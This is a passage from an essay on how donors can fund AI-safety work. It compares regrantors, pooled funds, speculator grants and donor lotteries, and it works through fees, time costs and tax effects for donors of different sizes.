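Regrantors who decide alone can move quickly, and Manifund thinks they make bolder grants than a committee would. Someone who had served on the Long-Term Future Fund told Manifund in 2023 that he preferred the fund's practice of averaging several managers' scores, and thought he made better grants as part of a team. Manifund replied that for grants below about $20,000 it would rather move faster. That seems right for most small grants, where a mistake costs a few thousand dollars, but less so for work that could do harm, because one overoptimistic regrantor is enough to fund it.

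A regrantor also may not spend the money as the donor intended. Manifund's guidance says that good regrants are often "local, small & fast", and that large funders should already know about groups that have raised $1 million. Yet in the 2025 cycle regrantors gave nearly a third of their money to three established organisations. Some of those grants may have been excellent, but a donor who wants to fund people nobody else would fund should read a regrantor's explanations of past grants before choosing that regrantor.

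### Other delegated budgets

This kind of delegation is older than Manifund. From 2012 Nick Beckstead, a researcher who later worked at Coefficient Giving, advised an anonymous private donor. They met every three weeks, followed the field through people they knew, and gave through a donor-advised fund they jointly controlled. They gave early support to the Centre for Effective Altruism, the Future of Life Institute and 80,000 Hours. In 2016 Beckstead wrote that such promising and neglected opportunities had become harder to find now that Coefficient was funding the same areas. *Risk-neutral donors should plan to make bets at the margin* cites the arrangement as evidence that medium-sized donors can do better with their money than a very large donor does with its last dollar.

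Beckstead later led the FTX Future Fund, which tried the same idea on a much larger scale in 2022. It gave budgets to many people outside its staff and paid them for the work. When FTX collapsed that November, the team resigned and left many promised grants unpaid. Manifund's regrantors avoid that danger by spending money that donors have already handed over. A researcher should still ask whether the money is in the account before resigning from a job.

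The Survival and Flourishing Fund has roughly 40 "speculators" who make fast grants. A grant from one of them also guarantees the applicant a place in the fund's next main round, and over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received such a grant. Speculators therefore act as the fund's first reviewers as well as its quickest source of money. The fund doesn't say whether outside donors can contribute, so an interested donor would have to ask.

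Lightcone Commons gives its "direct grantors" a reason to predict which projects its evaluators will like. Suppose a direct grantor pays a project $10,000 immediately. If the next round awards that project $30,000, the first $10,000 goes back into the grantor's budget. If the round awards only $4,000, the budget is $6,000 smaller. Grantors who predict well can keep spending, while the others run down their budgets. This rewards funding projects early, but it discourages grants to people whom only the grantor can judge, unless the value of their work becomes clear before the round.

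### A donor's own budget

In 2026 Manifund also began offering donors regrantor accounts that they fund themselves, with a minimum of $50,000. The donor chooses the recipients, and Manifund acts as fiscal sponsor and makes the payments. Many of Manifund's best regrantors had been AI company employees with good judgement who couldn't yet sell their shares, and it now wants such people to fund part of their own regranting budgets. It first tried this with a microgrant programme that the researcher Leo Gao ran.

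This option suits a donor with a lot of local knowledge and a donor-advised fund, because the money can reach a friend without the friend having to find a sponsor. It also puts the donor among people looking for the same kinds of projects. Its main drawback, compared with a private gift, is that the grant and the reasons for it become public.

### Does a newcomer's first $100,000 beat a professional's last?

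Manifund's main argument for part-time regrantors is that "Many people's first $100k of grants will beat a professional grantmaker's last $100k." A professional with a large budget funds the best projects first and works down to ones that barely justify the money, while someone new to giving can start with the best project they know of.

Suppose an engineer knows of a $30,000 project that would do 3 times as much good per dollar as a large funder's bar requires, a $30,000 project that would do 1.5 times as much, and a $40,000 project that would just meet the bar. The engineer's first $100,000 does 1.75 times as much good as the funder's last $100,000. If the engineer then runs out of people they know and gives another $100,000 to strangers, whose projects do 0.68 times as much good per dollar as the bar requires (the figure for a random draw in the earlier screening example), their average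 falls to about 1.2 times the bar.

The argument therefore supports many small budgets better than a few big ones. Manifund's larger plan for 2026 partly does the opposite, since three quarters of its starting money would go to people with a record of good grants, in pots of $200,000. That makes sense if experienced regrantors know of more projects or get better with practice, and Manifund has suggested that practice may help. But it means Manifund expects some people's second $100,000 to do more good than other people's first.

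The comparison also depends on which professional grantmaker the donor has in mind. Coefficient Giving's last $100,000 goes to something near the minimum standard it will fund. The Transformative AI Fund started with only about $0.9 million, so its last $100,000 is roughly its ninth. EA Funds believes there are enough good opportunities to use several times that sum. If so, the fund's next few grants should be well above a richer funder's minimum standard. A donor with $50,000 is usually choosing between a regrantor and a fund like this one, so Manifund's claim gives them less guidance than it seems to.

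The claim that many people will spend their first $100,000 well doesn't help a donor find one of them. Even Joel Becker, several of whose early grants turned out well, got less from his contacts than he had expected. In *Risk-neutral donors*, Carl Shulman treats choosing a delegate as a research task in itself, which takes time and can go wrong. Regrantors who have spent several years publishing the reasons for their grants are the easiest to check, but they are no longer spending their first $100,000.

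### The case for a pooled fund

EA Funds argues that most individuals will achieve more through a fund than alone, for three reasons. A fund sees more opportunities. Its staff gain expertise by reading thousands of applications and tracking what happens afterwards. It also spends less on administration per grant, because it has already set up its checks, payments and reporting, while a solo donor has to do nearly all of that work each time.

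Of these, deal flow is the strongest argument against picking recipients alone. The Transformative AI Fund takes open applications, so it can hear from people no regrantor has met. Deal flow is a weaker argument against regrantors, who can approach people who would never have applied, as Becker did with Robert Long. A donor who wants to reach both groups could reasonably split the money between the fund and a regrantor.

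A fund that is only a few months old is harder to credit with expertise. The Long-Term Future Fund's managers had read most of those thousands of applications, and several of them now give grants through Lightcone Commons or the smaller AI Risk Mitigation Fund. The new fund does have Lowe Lundin, who ran AI grantmaking at the Astralis Foundation and earlier worked in venture capital. Caleb Parikh, who led the old fund, advises him part-time. But the new fund had published no grants by 1 November, so a donor would be trusting these people and their plans. EA Funds asks donors to judge the new fund by its quarterly reports, and the first is due by the end of the year.

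No independent evaluator can vouch for the new Transformative AI Fund yet. In 2026, Giving What We Can approached eight possible evaluators of work on catastrophic risks, and only one, a nuclear weapons policy fund, was ready for assessment. Giving What We Can lists the Transformative AI Fund on its platform without recommending it, and plans to assess it in early 2027. Until it has the results, it is holding back much of what donors have given to its own Risks and Resilience Fund since October. A donor who wants this year's tax deduction can do something similar by paying into a donor-advised fund in December and choosing a recipient after the assessment comes out. That means a delay of two months, a small part of the next 12 to 18 months, which EA Funds thinks matter unusually much.

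A fund's cheaper operations help only if its grants are large enough. People at EA Funds have estimated that a grant costs roughly $3,000 to process, which is about 7% of the old fund's average grant of $43,000. That is no better than Manifund's 5%, although the 7% includes some of the managers' time and the 5% leaves out the regrantors'. The main saving is over a donor who would have to learn from scratch how to check a stranger's proposal.

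EA Funds makes an exception for well-connected donors, and Manifund favours regrantors, because both think contacts and specialised knowledge reveal projects that full-time staff miss. EA Funds would send donors without such contacts to professionals, while Manifund would send them to a regrantor who has the contacts but also has another job.

Splitting the money can suit donors with only a few contacts. A reader of Shulman's argument suggested that people working in an important field should keep back part of their giving for small gaps they happen to notice, since filling one directly saves a larger funder the trouble of looking at it. The rest can go to a fund or a regrantor. If no gap turns up during the year, the donor can give the reserve to the fund too.

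### Three donors compared

How much better a donor's own choice has to be than a regrantor's depends on the size of the donation, the value of the donor's time and the regrantor's fee. Suppose three donors each value an hour at $100, because they could have earned that and given it away. One has $5,000 and spends 10 hours choosing, another has $50,000 and spends 40 hours, and the third has $500,000 and spends 200 hours. A regrantor would charge each of them 5%.

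If t is the value of the donor's time as a share of the gift, each dollar the donor grants directly costs 1 + t dollars. Each dollar granted through a regrantor costs the donor 1.05 dollars. Giving directly is therefore better only if each dollar granted does more than (1 + t)/1.05 times as much good as a dollar granted by the regrantor.

| Gift | Hours | Cost of the time | Cost of the 5% charge | Edge needed if the tax is the same | Edge needed if the donor pays people personally |
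|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 10 | $1,000 (20%) | $250 | 14% | Slightly more than 14% |
| $50,000 | 40 | $4,000 (8%) | $2,500 | 3% | About 30% |
| $500,000 | 200 | $20,000 (4%) | $25,000 | None | About 50% |

When the tax is the same, as it is if the donor gives to a charity or through a sponsor that charges nothing, the smallest donor has to beat the regrantor by the most. If the regrantor's grants do 1.4 times as much good as the bar requires, the $5,000 donor has to find something that does 1.6 times as much to break even, while the $500,000 donor could break even with grants slightly worse than the regrantor's.

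Personal gifts reverse this order because they aren't tax-deductible. For the single donor with an income of $260,000, making $50,000 of grants through a regrantor costs $52,500, or $41,500 after saving about $11,000 in tax. Paying friends personally costs $50,000 plus $4,000 of time and saves no tax, so it costs 1.3 times as much. The last row assumes that a deduction saves 35 cents for each dollar above the standard deduction. The $5,000 donor probably doesn't itemise, so they lose little by paying a friend.

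A sponsor greatly reduces the middle donor's problem. If Manifund charges donors who run their own budgets the usual 5%, the same $50,000 of grants would cost $45,500, including the donor's time. The donor's choices would then have to be about 10% better than a regrantor's, rather than 30% better as with private gifts.

The calculation depends most on the number of hours the donor spends. A donor who already knows the recipient might need only 3 hours for a $5,000 grant, which costs 6% of the grant and cuts the required edge to about 1%. Ten hours is a reasonable guess for someone starting with a stranger's proposal, but that covers only reading the plan, one long call, two conversations with people who know the work, and the payment. Forty hours is a week of full-time work and 200 hours is five weeks, which few people with demanding jobs can spare. In a donor lottery, donors pool their money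 and a draw picks one of them to allocate the whole sum. Instead of spending 10 hurried hours, the $5,000 donor would have a 1 in 100 chance of needing to spend 200 careful ones.

Even the 14% edge is small compared with the differences in judgement in the earlier screening example, where a donor who knew the applicants achieved 2.46 times the bar, an impartial stranger 1.4 times, and a donor who couldn't refuse friends 1.07 times. If a good regrantor does about as well as the stranger, the knowledgeable donor should choose for themselves at any of the three sizes, unless most of the $500,000 would have to go to people they don't know. The donor who can't refuse friends should delegate, because no saving in fees would make up for their choices. The cost of time and the 5% charge should determine the choice only for donors whose judgement is close to a regrantor's.

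### How much money each route requires

A donor's choice also depends on what advisers and funds will accept. These are the sums in Manifund's November digest and in its offer to donors who want their own budgets:

| Sum | What it gives access to |
|---|---|
| Any amount | The Transformative AI Fund, and projects or regrantors on Manifund's website |
| $50,000 | A self-funded budget at Manifund, or a funder's place on Lightcone Commons |
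| $100,000 | Longview's private funds |
| $250,000 a year | A partnership with Coefficient Giving |
| $1 million a year | Longview's advice on giving |
| More than $1 million | Possible advice from Macroscopic |

Lightcone Commons asks only that a funder see a real chance of distributing $50,000 in the coming round. Its provisional list of first funders includes Timothy Telleen-Lawton, who planned to give about $200,000, and Andreas Stuhlmüller, about $100,000, compared with $10 million from Jaan Tallinn. The GTR AI Safety Fund invites other funders to join but publishes no minimum.

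Donors face these thresholds for the same reason that small applicants struggle with large foundations. An adviser has to learn what a donor wants, hold meetings and write recommendations, which takes about as long for a $20,000 donation as for a $200,000 one. A donor with $5,000 can therefore get expert help only from public material, such as a fund's reports or a regrantor's notes.

Donors can get round this by combining their gifts. Ten colleagues with $5,000 each could reach the lowest threshold together. If one of them spent 40 hours on behalf of the group, the time would cost 8% of the total, compared with 20% if each spent 10 hours alone. They would need to agree in advance who decides and what to do when the best candidate is a member's friend.
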